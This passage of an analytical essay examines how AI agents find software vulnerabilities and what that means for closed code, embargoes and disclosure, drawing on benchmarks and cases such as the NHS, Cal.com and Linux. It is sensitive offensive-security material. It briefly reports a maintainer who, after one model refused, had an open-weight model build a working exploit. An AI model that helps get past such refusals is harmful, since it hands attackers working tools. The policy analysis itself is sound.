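The same group then tested seven models on the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026). Each agent got one of 12 components, a debugger, and a disassembler, which turns machine code back into readable instructions. The agents had no internet access and no hint of where a flaw might be. A report counted only if the crash it described happened again on a fresh machine. GPT-6 Sol found 116 flaws at about $37 each in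 model fees, and the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 19 at $11 each. Agents searching open code have cost about as much per flaw, though the targets were too different for a proper comparison.

Nobody outside Microsoft could repeat the test with the source, but Kim and colleagues did compare results with and without symbols, which make the binary easier to read. Symbols are the names that programmers gave to functions and data, and the researchers could download them for Windows. GPT-6 Sol found 44 flaws without symbols using two million tokens per component, but with them it had found 46 after one million. The names therefore roughly halved the tokens it needed, and a company that withholds them keeps that much protection. This estimate rests on a single run without symbols, and removing them reduced performance only in the components that handle file systems.

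Agents often read binaries through a decompiler, which reconstructs source code from machine code. AI decompilers write cleaner code than older ones, but *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* (Liu, Raff and Micinski, 2026) found that the code can be wrong without looking wrong. Of the reconstructed functions that passed every supplied test, 4.9 per cent behaved differently from the original on other inputs, and for one system the figure was 13 per cent. A known vulnerability could also disappear from the reconstructed code. An agent that read only that code would miss the flaw, which is one reason to test the real program as well.

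### What an update gives away

Attackers can also learn about a flaw by comparing the old binary with the fixed one. In *CyberBinGym*, Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) compiled the code from before and after the fixes for 100 known flaws in 53 open-source projects, then removed the symbols. They gave AI agents both binaries but no source and no description of the flaw. GPT-5.6 triggered the right flaw in 88 cases, at an average cost of $28 and in about two hours. In 20 cases it built an exploit that broke into a test server. The open-weight Kimi K3 triggered 64 flaws and exploited none.

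The researchers also withheld the fixed version for 20 of the tasks. Without it, GPT-5.6 triggered 11 flaws instead of 18 and exploited two instead of five. By the conversion above, having the fixed binary made the search nearly three times as fast, a bigger advantage than having the source gave in most of these trials. Closed code is therefore poorly protected in the n-day period.

Ordinary hardening seemed to help more. When the researchers recompiled the programs with standard protections against memory attacks, GPT-5.6 could repeat only two of its 20 exploits. They caution that chance and faults in the test servers account for part of the drop.

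### Services that stay on their owner's servers

Someone attacking a web service from outside can't download the program and has to learn about it from its responses. *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation* (2026) suggests that finding a flaw is then harder than exploiting it. Five AI agents found about half of 50 web flaws on their own, but could exploit up to 90 per cent when the researchers told them what the flaw was.

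*Discovery or Memorization?* (2026) covers 132 flaws in business logic, where a program runs as its developers wrote it but its rules let someone do more than they should. All six AI systems tested did better with the source code, though the largest gain was six times the smallest. Sixty-nine of the flaws were not solved by any system, with or without the source.

Aikido's *Why code access drives higher ROI in AI pentesting* reports the largest difference. In more than 1,000 test attacks, AI agents found seven times as many severe flaws when they had the customer's code, and needed 15 launches per finding instead of 31. But Aikido has a commercial interest in persuading customers to share their code, and those who agree may run different software from those who refuse.

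*RECEIPT* (2026) seems to favour secrecy even more, but its comparison mixes the value of the source with the value of better AI. Three scanners that probed 50 web applications from outside found no cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run code in another visitor's browser. AI agents with the source could use pages in all 50 applications and reported 27 findings. Only one of the three scanners used a language model.

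The trials that allow a rough estimate of λ give these values.

| Target | Trial | With source | Without source | Rough λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android apps, attacked from the same phone | Zhang and colleagues | 42% succeeded | 40% succeeded | 1.05 |
| Servers behind those apps | Zhang and colleagues | 23% succeeded | 17% succeeded | 1.5 |
| Customers' systems | Aikido | 15 launches per finding | 31 launches per finding | 2.1 |
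| Ten web programs | *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks* | 88% detected | 61% detected | 2.3 |
| Four binary programs | *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks* | 90% detected | 8% detected | 26 |

Even with a λ of 2, if a company does 90 per cent of the defensive work on its own service, the formula for the open-to-closed ratio implies that publishing the code would nearly double attackers' discoveries. Hiding the code gives more protection if the company also notices and blocks strangers' probing.

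### Code that attackers already have

Closing a public code repository doesn't delete the copies other people have made. When NHS England began to close its repositories, the blogger Terence Eden wrote on shkspr.mobi that he had helped to back up every one of them and that the licence allows anyone to republish them. An attacker with such a copy still has the full advantage of having the source code for every flaw in that copy.

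Closing the source of an open program can hide only the flaws that developers add afterwards, because old copies of the code remain public. Flaws in open code have lasted about four years on average. If developers are equally likely to fix any flaw at any time, and new flaws replace old ones at a steady rate, about 78 per cent of the flaws in the program a year after closure will also be in the old copies. If AI review cut the average life of a flaw to one year, the share would be 37 per cent.

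The copies are also more useful to attackers than to volunteers. An attacker can test whether an old flaw still works on the live service. A volunteer who spots the same flaw can't see whether the owner has fixed it or write a patch for the current code.

### How hard do closed vendors search?

Owners who hide their source code have to search it well themselves, and Microsoft's record on the Windows kernel is mixed. Kim and colleagues gave the agents a version from December 2025, then retested the crashes on a version released nine months later. Of the flaws the agents had found, 146 still crashed the newer version. Model fees for all the experiments came to $53,500, or about $370 per surviving flaw, and the researchers did not have the source code that Microsoft's staff can read.

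Microsoft had not neglected these components, however, and its later updates fixed 228 vulnerabilities in them. That count doesn't show whether its staff, its AI tools or outsiders found the flaws. Microsoft may also know about some of the 146 and consider them minor. In Kim and colleagues' comparison of the seven models, about a quarter of the findings were of kinds that might let an attacker take control of the machine, nearly half could leak data, and the rest only caused a crash. Three components that read disk images accounted for three-quarters of all the findings, so the models found fewer flaws in the rest of the kernel.

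AI agents have also found thousands of old flaws in open code, so the 146 survivors don't show that closed vendors search their own code less thoroughly than outsiders search open code. Some closed vendors, such as Palo Alto Networks, have used AI to look for flaws in their own products. Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* describes more than 500 hours of tests at another security company, which concluded that the model can improve a strong security programme but can't run one alone.

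Customers can't check how thorough such efforts are, because a closed vendor doesn't have to publish how much of its code it has scanned or how many findings it has left unfixed. The companies making them are also large and have security specialists. A small company that closes its code is as short of money and staff as a small open project, and it also loses the help of volunteers.

### Cal.com and Discourse

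Cal.com, which makes software for booking appointments, closed its code in April 2026 after publishing it for five years. In *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*, Bailey Pumfleet wrote that anyone can now use AI to search a public code base systematically, and that being open source is increasingly like giving attackers "the blueprints to the vault". He also wrote that AI security products each found different vulnerabilities in Cal.com's code, so the company could not establish what was secure.

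The evidence on web services gives him some support. Cal.com runs its main product on its own servers, where having the source probably makes an attacker's search about twice as fast. But the company released an open version for hobbyists, Cal.diy, so attackers can still read whatever code the two versions share. Pumfleet says the commercial version has diverged a good deal, with major rewrites of how it logs users in and handles data. Closing the source can protect those rewrites. Large customers who run the commercial version themselves still get its code through a private repository, according to AlternativeTo's *Cal.com is going closed source with a major shift in its license*, so keeping the code secret also depends on them.

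Pumfleet's point about the scanners supports both sides, since both attackers and friendly strangers may find what the company's own scans missed. According to the website WhyOps, the security firm Gecko Security had used AI to find flaws in Cal.com's service that allowed a complete takeover of users' accounts, and published them in January. An advocate of closure would point to how much AI could find while the code was public, while an advocate of openness would reply that the finder was not a criminal.

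Discourse, the forum software company, announced within days that it would keep its source code open. It argued that AI can also attack binaries and running services, and that a web application already sends much of its code to every visitor's browser. If a company closes the rest, attackers can still study the product from outside, but only the company's own staff can examine the full code, which Discourse calls "a reduction in defensive capacity".

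Discourse is right that attackers can manage without the source, but in most of these trials they did noticeably worse without it. Its claim that closing the source loses defenders is stronger, since hundreds of outside developers have contributed security patches to its code. Its most striking evidence is the 50 security issues it fixed in one release, but it found those with its own scans, which a closed company could also have run. Discourse also says that it has seen no evidence in 13 years that openness made it less secure, but it has no closed version for comparison, and AI review was not cheap for most of that time. Discourse can also patch every forum it hosts within hours, which many other owners of public code cannot do.

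Discourse suspects that Cal.com's real reasons were commercial. Public code lets a competitor copy the product and sell it for less, users of open projects argue with the company's decisions, and investors ask why it gives away what they paid for. Sacra's *Cal.com adopts restrictive licensing model*, a piece of investor research, similarly describes the change as a way to steer larger customers towards paying, and compares it with licence changes at HashiCorp, Elastic and Redis. This doesn't prove what Cal.com's managers were thinking, and a measure taken for commercial reasons can also improve security. Discourse has an interest too, because it has built its business and reputation on open code.

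### The NHS withdraws its code

NHS England's standards tell its teams to publish new code. On 29 April 2026 it issued an internal note, SDLC-8, with the opposite instruction. Neowin's *NHS is apparently shutting down most of its open source repos* quotes the note as saying all repositories "must be private by default", because AI models can now take in and reason about code on a large scale. Teams had until 11 May to comply. Willison (2026), in *GDS weighs in on the NHS's decision to retreat from Open Source*, says the NHS was responding to vulnerabilities reported to it through Anthropic's Project Glasswing.

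On 14 May the Government Digital Service (GDS), which sets standards for the British government's online services, advised public bodies to keep their code open by default. Its guidance, *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*, does not mention the NHS. GDS accepts that source code can "modestly" reduce an attacker's uncertainty and speed up the search for weaknesses, and that AI may increase the effect. But it says the main risk comes from the weaknesses and from owners who can't repair them quickly. It advises bodies that want to close some code to write down who the attacker is, how publication would help them and how that could lead to harm, and to review the decision periodically.

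The word "modestly" fits the trials on phone apps better than those on web services, the guidance's main subject. The guidance includes no measurements of its own and attributes its view of the risk to "user research". Its warning that code may already have been copied is a better argument against what the NHS did. The Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), which campaigns for public bodies to publish their software, adds in *NHS England should not hide public code behind closed doors* (2026) that attackers can still analyse the systems in use.

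The order was supposed to be temporary, but six months later the FSFE saw no sign of a reversal. *Public code does not stay public by itself* (Näder, 2026) reports that about a third of the repositories at four NHS-related organisations had disappeared from public view since May, at least 152 of them since the beginning of September. The missing repositories include code for vaccination and screening services, where a flaw could expose patients' records. But they also include documentation, standards for exchanging data, and the code that analysts use to produce health statistics. Attackers would gain much less from these, and outsiders can no longer check how the NHS calculates its figures.

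### Buying time

Hiding the source makes most sense as a way to give a small team more time to fix flaws. An unnamed source quoted by Neowin said that most NHS repositories would stay private "until we're on top of that risk". A reader's comment on shkspr.mobi's *NHS goes to war against open source* (2026) quotes another source, who told Digital Health News that NHS England doubted it had the capacity to maintain open code. A team that already has more reports than it can handle gains little from more volunteers, and while its code is public, anyone with an AI model can find the flaws it hasn't yet fixed.

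Suppose, as an invented example, that attackers with the source would take two months on average to find a serious flaw in a web service, and that λ is 2, so without the source they would take four. The chance that they find nothing in the next three months is 22 per cent if the code is open and 47 per cent if it is closed. Closing the code therefore helps a lot if the team can repair its worst flaws in that time. Over a year the chances fall to 0.2 and 5 per cent, so if the team makes no repairs, attackers will almost certainly find a serious flaw either way. These figures assume that nobody copied the code before it was closed.

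Critics reply that teams tend not to use the time well. The Government Digital Service warns that a private repository gives a false sense of security and makes repairs less urgent. It also expects closing a repository to become a "one-way door", because private code drifts away from the standards it would have to meet before publication. The NHS's failure to reopen its repositories after six months fits that prediction, though it could also mean that there were many flaws and too few staff to fix them quickly. Outsiders who might have found and repaired some of those flaws can no longer see the current code.

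Under the guidance, managers of an understaffed team should either provide staff or retire the system, and making the code private is no substitute. The guidance allows exceptions only for systems that already meet its minimum standard for maintenance. This rules out closing the code while a team waits for the staff it has requested, which is when a delay is most useful. Hiring takes months, and a health service can't just switch off a vaccination system. A closure with an end date and a list of repairs to finish before reopening would answer much of the criticism. It would help most with code that few people have copied.

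Theory doesn't settle the matter either. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (2026) uses game theory to support the view that open scrutiny helps people find and fix problems, and suggests that more searchers would strengthen that result. But its model leaves out what happens after someone discovers a vulnerability, which is when understaffed teams struggle.

Neither side has data on outcomes. *Open by Default After AI* (Kimmich and John, 2026) criticises NHS England for publishing no threat model and no evidence that closure took any real advantage away from attackers. There is also no evidence that closure has harmed patients or led to more break-ins, and Cal.com and Discourse have not published figures that would allow a comparison of their security since April. The NHS could provide comparative figures. The four organisations have withdrawn about a third of their repositories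 and left the rest public, so they could record how many serious flaws are found in each group, who reports them and how long each repair takes. They did not choose which repositories to withdraw at random, but they could allow for some of the differences by matching services of similar size and age.

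## Can a vulnerability found by AI be kept secret?

The NHS hid its code to gain time for repairs. Most open projects leave the code public and keep only the flaw secret, under an embargo that lasts until a fix is ready. This works if nobody else finds the flaw in the meantime. In 2026, maintainers of the Linux kernel and other projects that many people search for flaws noticed that separate groups were reporting the same AI-found flaw within days of each other. The kernel's developers stopped treating such flaws as secret. There is much less evidence about projects that few people search, and an embargo may still be worthwhile for them.

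### How rare was rediscovery?

During an embargo, users don't know about the flaw, so they can't switch off the faulty feature or watch for attacks. This does them no harm as long as nobody else finds the flaw. But if an attacker finds it two weeks into a 90-day embargo, the attacker could exploit it for almost eleven weeks before users are warned.

In the RAND study by Ablon and Bogart, about 5.7 per cent of secret flaws became known to others within a year. They divided their 14 years of records into equal intervals. At the end of each one, they counted the secret flaws that somebody else had found and published, then removed them from the stock. The yearly figure is the median loss over one-year intervals, and the median for 90-day intervals was 0.87 per cent. If the yearly risk is spread evenly, the chance of rediscovery within 90 days is 1 − 0.943^(90/365), or 1.4 per cent. RAND's 90-day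 figure is probably lower because a few intervals with many rediscoveries hardly affect a median. At either rate, rediscovery during a three-month embargo was very unlikely.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found higher rates among flaws reported to software makers. They collected more than 2,600 reports, nearly all of high or critical severity, and counted how many flaws a second party had independently reported before they became public. The overall share was 12.7 per cent. It was 10.8 per cent for Chrome (195 of 1,798), 14 per cent for Firefox, 21.9 per cent for Android (77 of 352) and 3.5 per cent for OpenSSL (two of 57).

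Their first version, published three months earlier, put the rate at 15 to 20 per cent. They lowered it after discovering that many of Chrome's duplicates came from Google's own automated testing, or from one person reporting the same bug twice. The Android data needed no correction. Lawfare's *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities* reports that 19 per cent of the flaws in those data had a second finder within 90 days, about 22 times RAND's figure for the same period.

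RAND's group had reason to collect flaws that others would overlook, whereas at least one outsider or Google employee had already reported each of the Android flaws. An embargo begins with such a report, so the Android figure is the better guide to how well embargoes worked before AI. Neither study counts people who found a flaw and told nobody.

### The same flaw in the same week

In April 2026 Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for large open-source projects, asked in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a discussion on the oss-security mailing list, whether embargoes still made sense for flaws found with large language models (LLMs). He was tempted to assume that anyone else could easily find such flaws too. Clemens Lang of Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, replied that several independent groups using AI were reporting the same issue while it was still under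 embargo. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux kernel maintainer, saw such duplicate reports within the few days it takes to get a fix into the kernel.

On 17 May Linus Torvalds wrote that bugs found by AI are "pretty much by definition not secret" (Tom's Hardware, *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports*). He complained that the kernel's private security list had become almost unmanageable. People who ran the same tools on the same code couldn't see one another's reports there. He said the list's members spent their time forwarding reports and explaining that someone had fixed the bug a week or a month earlier (GamingOnLinux, *Linux head says AI tools are great*, 2026).

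Willy Tarreau, another kernel maintainer, had already drafted new reporting rules, and the project adopted them for Linux 7.1. As they stood in September, the rules in the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* said that anyone who used AI to find a bug "must treat it as public", because such bugs "systematically surface simultaneously across multiple researchers, often on the same day".

The rules don't ask people to publish everything. Reporters should say that they have a reproducer, a working demonstration of the bug, but share it only with maintainers who ask. Anyone unsure whether a bug is serious enough for the security list should report it privately. Maintainers can still delay the fix for a bug that isn't public, but only for seven days after the fix is ready, or 14 in exceptional cases. They release fixes for public bugs immediately, and AI-found bugs now count as public.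 Earlier Linux kernel documentation made an exception for bugs that anyone could find by repeating a widely available automated scan, so the change puts AI review in the same category.

The kernel team has not published a count of duplicates to support "systematically". Douglas Bagnall, who works on Samba, a program that lets different operating systems share files, estimated that maybe a third of Samba's valid security bugs had more than one reporter. That rate is high by 2017 standards, but it also means about two-thirds had only one known finder.

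### How long would the secret last?

If others rediscover a flaw at random, after seven days on average, the chance that it is still secret after *t* days is exp(−*t*/7). That chance is 37 per cent after seven days, 14 per cent after 14 days, and about three in a million after 90 days. Some companies still plan to keep flaws secret for longer than this would allow. The security firm Wiz originally intended to disclose a flaw in the programming language PHP nine weeks after finding it with AI, according to the timeline that Willison reproduces.

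Seven days is a reasonable guess for the average wait before a flaw is reported a second time in the most heavily searched parts of the kernel, but it is too short for Samba. If Samba keeps a typical report private for 30 days, and a third of its flaws are reported again in that time, two-thirds would stay secret for the full 30 days. The average wait for a second report would then be about 74 days.

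Most people who rediscover a flaw may also be friendly. If only one in ten is an attacker, and somebody finds the flaw every seven days on average, the average wait for an attacker is 70 days. The chance that no attacker finds the flaw is then 90 per cent over seven days and 28 per cent over 90 days. Nobody knows the true share of attackers, because they don't report the flaws they find. Jacob Bachmeyer, who argued on the mailing list for refusing embargoes on AI-found flaws, emphasised that a maintainer can't tell who else has run the same tool and kept the results.

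Rediscoveries may also come in clusters. Herr and colleagues found that more than 60 per cent of rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. This may be partly because many flaws became public soon afterwards, and later finds were not counted. A new AI model could also lead many people to search the same code in the same week. The risk of rediscovery would then be highest in the first few days, and a flaw that had no second report after a month might be less likely to be rediscovered than the formula suggests.

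### Projects that nobody else is searching

The duplicates come from popular projects, where many people run AI tools. A small project may have only one person doing so. On the mailing list, ROI AI, a company that sells AI analysis, objected that it had reported "a dozen or so" flaws to one major project and heard of no duplicates. If a third of that project's flaws had a second reporter, as Samba's do, the chance of 12 reports without a duplicate would be less than 1 per cent. But Bachmeyer pointed out that many maintainers no longer reply to AI-generated reports, so hearing of no duplicates is weak evidence that there were none.

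Stanley passed on a better objection from colleagues. They argued that because AI services are slow and expensive, saying someone else could find the same flaw with the same service is like saying anyone can find any flaw with enough time and money. Experiments partly support them. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested whether three models could find six flaws linked to Anthropic's Mythos Preview when told which file to search. GPT-5.5 found two, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none.

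*HoF-Bench* (2026) gave ten models the source code of real programs in which AI had already found vulnerabilities. Together, the models could find most of these again, but no single run could find most of them. Repeated scans helped, and spreading the scans over different models helped more, because the vulnerabilities that each model missed were only partly the same.

The chance that someone else finds the same flaw depends on how many people are searching as well as on how good the models are. If a single scan has a 2 per cent chance of finding the flaw, and strangers run 100 independent scans of a popular program in a week, the chance that at least one finds it is 87 per cent. If the flaw is in an obscure program that gets one scan a month, the chance over 90 days is only 6 per cent. An embargo makes sense only for the obscure program, even though the same model found the flaw in both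 cases.

Maintainers can't see how many strangers are scanning their project's code, and the number can rise quickly. The file-copying program rclone received about 20 security reports through GitHub in its first ten years. In one month of 2026 it received more than 40, according to a maintainer's comment that Willison quotes. Bachmeyer suggested dropping the embargo when a duplicate report arrives. Maintainers could also scan the code several times themselves with cheap models, and assume that attackers know about any flaw that keeps turning up.

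Stanley also worried that when developers use public AI services to fix a secret flaw, its details might end up in the models' training data. His colleagues answered that new data takes about six months to reach those models, while his projects' embargoes last 90 days at most. Under some business licences, providers also promise not to train on customers' data. For now, the risk of a leak through training seems much smaller than the risk of rediscovery.

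### What a public fix gives away

Even if nobody rediscovers a flaw, the repair can reveal it. Many open-source projects put a fix into their public code days or weeks before they release a version that users can install. During that time, anyone can see what changed, but users can't protect themselves unless they build the program from the latest code.

Maintainers used to rely on nobody noticing which public code changes fixed vulnerabilities. In *Pre-notification dilemmas* (2023), curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, argued that a vulnerability could stay secret after its fix was public, because an attacker would need serious effort and insight to recognise that one of many changes was a security repair, and still more to turn it into an attack. The group that coordinates embargoes among Linux distributors (the companies and volunteers who package Linux for users) disagreed. Its policy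 didn't allow embargoes on flaws with public fixes, so Stenberg stopped warning its members in advance.

AI makes Stenberg's argument harder to defend. In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, Anil Madhavapeddy (2026) describes a flaw in cohttp, a library he helps maintain for building web servers in the OCaml programming language. The flaw let visitors read files outside a website's shared folder. Someone found it with Anthropic's Claude Fable and reported it on 11 August. Madhavapeddy published a proposed fix on 14 August, according to OSV's *Path traversal in Cohttp.Path.resolve_local_file* (2026). About ten minutes later, his own website began to receive requests that tried to exploit that kind of flaw. He released the repaired version on 22 August.

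Automated scanners try similar requests on websites all the time, so one server's records can't prove that somebody was reacting to the fix. His experience with his own AI agent is stronger evidence. Before studying the fix closely, he told the agent roughly what the problem was, and it found several related flaws and built a working attack in under a minute. Claude Fable had refused to help, so he used the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro. He concludes that a rumour is enough, whether it comes from a question on a mailing list or an odd change in a forgotten copy of the code. He also cites a 2024 experiment in which an agent based on GPT-4 exploited 13 of 15 known flaws when it had their public descriptions, but only one without them.

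Sometimes a fix never reaches the released version. Projects often maintain older releases alongside their main code, and someone has to copy each security fix into every release that users still run, which developers call backporting. In *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026), Nisimi, of Orca Security, said he was scanning public code for fixes that maintainers had made in the main code but not in the latest release. He said his results were "in the thousands". The maintainers usually knew they were fixing a vulnerability, and the note attached to the change often included the security advisory's number, which led him to his most severe findings. He blames small teams that copy fixes by hand or set up automation and then don't use it.

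A faulty fix creates a similar danger, because it shows attackers where to look without removing the vulnerability. Markovic (2026), in *Incomplete security patches show hackers where to look next*, reports that a growing share of fixes turn out to be incomplete or bypassable.

### How the Dirty Frag embargo broke

Someone reading a public fix, without using AI, also broke the best-known embargo of 2026, which covered a pair of Linux kernel flaws called Dirty Frag. The flaws let an ordinary user of a machine take full control of it. Hyunwoo Kim reported them to the kernel's security team, which agreed to an embargo until 12 May. Developers then put a fix for one of the flaws into the public code without mentioning security in its description.

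Brad Spengler, a Linux security specialist, posted a link to the change without comment. He usually does this when he has recognised a security fix, according to Rants of a deranged squirrel's *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* (2026). A developer called Trevor saw it, worked out the flaw and published an exploit on 7 May, five days early. Kim then published the full details because the secret was out. Only one of the two flaws had a fix at that point, according to iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*. Users could protect themselves by disabling parts of the kernel, but this also disabled a common way of encrypting network traffic.

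Trevor hadn't known about the embargo. "I cannot break an embargo which I never entered into," he told iTnews. Embargoes had also failed in this way before AI could help. When the processor flaws Meltdown and Spectre were still secret, one vendor quietly put fixes into its public code, thinking nobody would notice. AI now lets many more people do what Spengler and Trevor did, and check every change to a project.

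Makers of closed software have a similar problem, because researchers and attackers routinely compare Apple's and Microsoft's updates with the previous versions. The trial by Wijayadi and colleagues showed that AI agents can do this well too. But makers of closed software reveal a fix only when they release the update, so customers can install it as soon as attackers can study it, whereas attackers had an eight-day start in the cohttp case.

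### How soon do attacks follow?

Measurements of how quickly attackers exploit vulnerabilities appear to conflict. Madhavapeddy cites a mean time to exploit of minus seven days, down from about 63 days in 2018–19, and infers that attacks now come before the patch. He adds that attackers tried to exploit flaws in two open-source tools within hours of the public warning, 20 for Langflow and nine for marimo. But *SoK* (2026), a November survey of AI in vulnerability research, concludes that the time from disclosure to attack "has not shortened noticeably".

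The mean time from patch to first attack can be negative even when most attacks come after the patch. If attackers exploit nine flaws ten days after the patch and one flaw 160 days before it, the mean is minus seven days. *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) summarises figures from the security company VulnCheck for the first half of 2026, which describe the typical case better. Of the flaws that attackers are known to have used, half were first used within 80 days of disclosure, compared with 120 days a year earlier. About 23 per cent were first used on or before the day of disclosure.

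Attackers therefore seem to be getting faster, but by much less than the nine-hour case suggests. VulnCheck also found confirmed attacks on only 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI (1.3 per cent), about the same share as for vulnerabilities in general. The share may rise, because many of these flaws are new and nobody detects every attack. Still, for most flaws a broken embargo probably leads to no attack. Secrecy matters most for the few flaws that attackers would want to use, which are also the ones the most people are looking for.

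### Shorter embargoes, open reports and private fixes

Tarreau now releases fixes as soon as they are ready. He wrote in the mailing-list discussion that embargoes work against security, because they leave users exposed to anyone lucky enough to find the same problem. He also leaves unnecessary details out of the note that accompanies each fix. This removes the kind of clue that led Nisimi to his worst findings, though Dirty Frag showed that an expert can manage without it.

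Publishing the *report* before a fix exists is riskier, because it turns a possible leak into a certain one. Suppose that a private fix takes F days and that an attacker finds the flaw at random, after *m* days on average. Attackers then know about the flaw for an average of

F − *m*(1 − exp(−F/*m*))

days before the fix comes out. If the maintainers publish the report at once, attackers may know about it for as long as the fix takes. Publication therefore reduces the exposure only if working in public produces a fix within the times in this table.

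| Average wait until an attacker finds the flaw | If a private fix takes 14 days | If a private fix takes 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 17 years (RAND's 5.7% a year) | 20 minutes | 16 hours |
| 70 days | 1.3 days | 39 days |
| 7 days | 8 days | 83 days |

At RAND's rate, publishing a flaw immediately was almost always a mistake. At 70 days, it is still a mistake for a team that can fix the flaw privately in two weeks, but it can make sense for a team that would take three months. The calculation slightly understates the case for publication, because it assumes that every attacker can use a report at once and that a warning doesn't help users. The kernel's rule against publishing reproducers should slow some attackers down.

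Working in public can speed up repairs. Stanley wrote that his projects were "bursting at the seams" and that open reports would let a much larger group of developers help. The volume of private reports was also causing accidents that broke embargoes before fixes were ready. Bagnall gave a reason to keep coordinating fixes: AI makes it easier to build an exploit from a patch or an announcement. If one distributor publishes its fix first, attackers can use it against other distributors' customers.

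Immediate publication helps projects with no spare developers least. The Linux news site LWN reported that in 2025 Nick Wellnhofer, who maintained the widely used library libxml2, decided to make security reports public as soon as they arrived and fix them when somebody had time. He thought most of the secrecy around security issues was theatre, and hoped that openness would bring in contributors. If nobody comes forward, users of such a library are left with a publicly known flaw and no date for a fix.

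A shorter embargo helps only if the maintainers can fix the flaw before it ends. Chrome's developers are well staffed, but *SoK* found that in 2026 they took a median of 16 to 26 days to fix flaws in outside reports that named an AI system as the finder. If rediscovery takes seven days on average, a flaw has only a 2 to 10 per cent chance of staying secret until such a fix is ready. At that rate, somebody else would have a 63 per cent chance of finding a kernel flaw even in the seven days that the rules allow for distributors to prepare.

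Projects can close the gap between a public fix and its release by writing the fix in a private copy of the code, then publishing the fix and the release together. Open-source licences allow this. This approach would have removed cohttp's eight-day gap, though users would still have had to install the update. But fewer people review and test a fix written in private, and the kernel's documentation warns that small closed groups are less likely to find the best fix. Google goes further with Chrome and prioritises getting fixes to users over publishing them in the code. Madhavapeddy says that OCaml's developers can't do the same, because they don't control the machines that run their software.

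When few people are searching a project for vulnerabilities and its maintainer is active, it is probably safest to report and fix a vulnerability privately, release the fix the day it is ready, and end the secrecy early if someone else reports the same vulnerability. The Linux kernel's developers can expect that second report within days, so they lose little by working in public from the start.

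## Does finding more bugs leave fewer to find?

Fixing a vulnerability quickly makes a program safer only if attackers can't easily find another. Suppose AI review removes 18 flaws from a program. If the program had 20, an attacker who searches at random will need ten times as long to find one of the two that remain. If it had 20,000, the search will take barely any longer than before. When AI can read public code at almost no cost, transparency therefore favours defenders if there are few enough flaws to clear, but mostly helps attackers if the flaws are practically endless. Older studies suggest that years of searching slowly clear old code of flaws. Large-scale AI review has not yet visibly done this for Firefox, the program with the best data, and new code keeps adding flaws.

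### Sparse or dense?

In *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities* (Schneier on Security, 2014), Bruce Schneier asked whether American intelligence agencies should report the flaws they find or keep them for attacks. If vulnerabilities are sparse, he wrote, every fix improves security. If they are plentiful, American and Chinese agencies will mostly find different ones, and fixing those the Americans find will barely hinder the Chinese. He thought they were plentiful, but that some were much easier to find than others. Two searchers are then likely to find the same easy flaws, as happened with Heartbleed, so fixing a flaw often does stop someone else from exploiting it.

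In *Cybersecurity as Realpolitik*, Geer (2014) argued that removing one flaw of six is a real improvement, but removing one of 6,000 has no detectable value. He believed flaws were scarce enough for the American government to buy every one on the market and publish them, which would make its adversaries' stockpiles worthless. But he had heard of web programs so large that only machines could have written them, and said machine-made flaws might change his answer, though he didn't know in which direction.

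Errata Security's *vulns are sparse code is dense* (2016) proposed a third answer, that enough work can clean up a particular program, such as OpenSSL or Chrome, but the world has an enormous amount of code and people keep changing it. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) is more pessimistic, and argues that any modern software in use always has more undiscovered flaws.

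The cost of searching partly reconciles these views, because defenders only need to fix the flaws their attackers can afford to find. A program might have thousands of flaws, but an attacker with $10,000 could find only 20 of them. Fixing those 20 would stop that attacker, but not a government with a thousand times the budget, or the same attacker a year later with a better AI model.

### Rescorla finds no clear decline

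In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), the security engineer Eric Rescorla made the first serious attempt to measure whether the supply of undiscovered flaws was shrinking. He reasoned that if it was, people should report fewer flaws in any one version of a program as it ages. He used data from ICAT, a public American index of vulnerabilities, to examine Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. None showed a statistically significant decline in reports. He also grouped 1,391 flaws by the year in which they had first appeared, and found a clear decline in reports only for those from 1999.

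He then pooled all the data, knowing this would exaggerate any decline because a program released in 2000 couldn't yet have produced a five-year-old flaw. He gave the resulting half-life, the time searchers take to find half the flaws, as about 2.5 years in one passage and 3.5 in another. His fitted curve implies 2.8.

Rescorla's samples were small, with only 39 flaws for FreeBSD and 51 for Red Hat. Reports tended downwards for three of the four programs, but varied too much from quarter to quarter for him to rule out chance. He also had no measure of how hard people were searching. If the number of searchers doubles while the number of flaws halves, reports stay level even though the program has become much safer. He acknowledged both problems and claimed only that he could not rule out a constant rate from the data.

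He drew a practical conclusion about disclosure. Let C be the cost of the attacks that follow when a flaw and its fix become public, and P the extra cost if attackers have already been using it in secret. Publishing costs C for certain. Staying silent costs C + P, but only if attackers find the flaw themselves, which has probability *p*. Publication therefore pays only if

*p*(C + P) > C.

If P is half of C, *p* has to exceed two-thirds. In the RAND study, 5.7 per cent of secret flaws became known to others each year. At that rate, *p* would take about 19 years to reach two-thirds, so keeping the flaw secret looks sensible. If somebody rediscovers the flaw after seven days on average, as may happen in the busiest parts of the Linux kernel, and one rediscoverer in ten is an attacker, *p* reaches two-thirds in 11 weeks. The rule counted against disclosure in 2004, but it now favours disclosure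 for code that many people search with AI.

Rescorla also noted that a closed vendor might avoid the dilemma by fixing flaws without announcing them, which open projects generally can't do. That option is less useful now that AI agents can work out a flaw by comparing the binaries from before and after the fix.

### OpenBSD's old code

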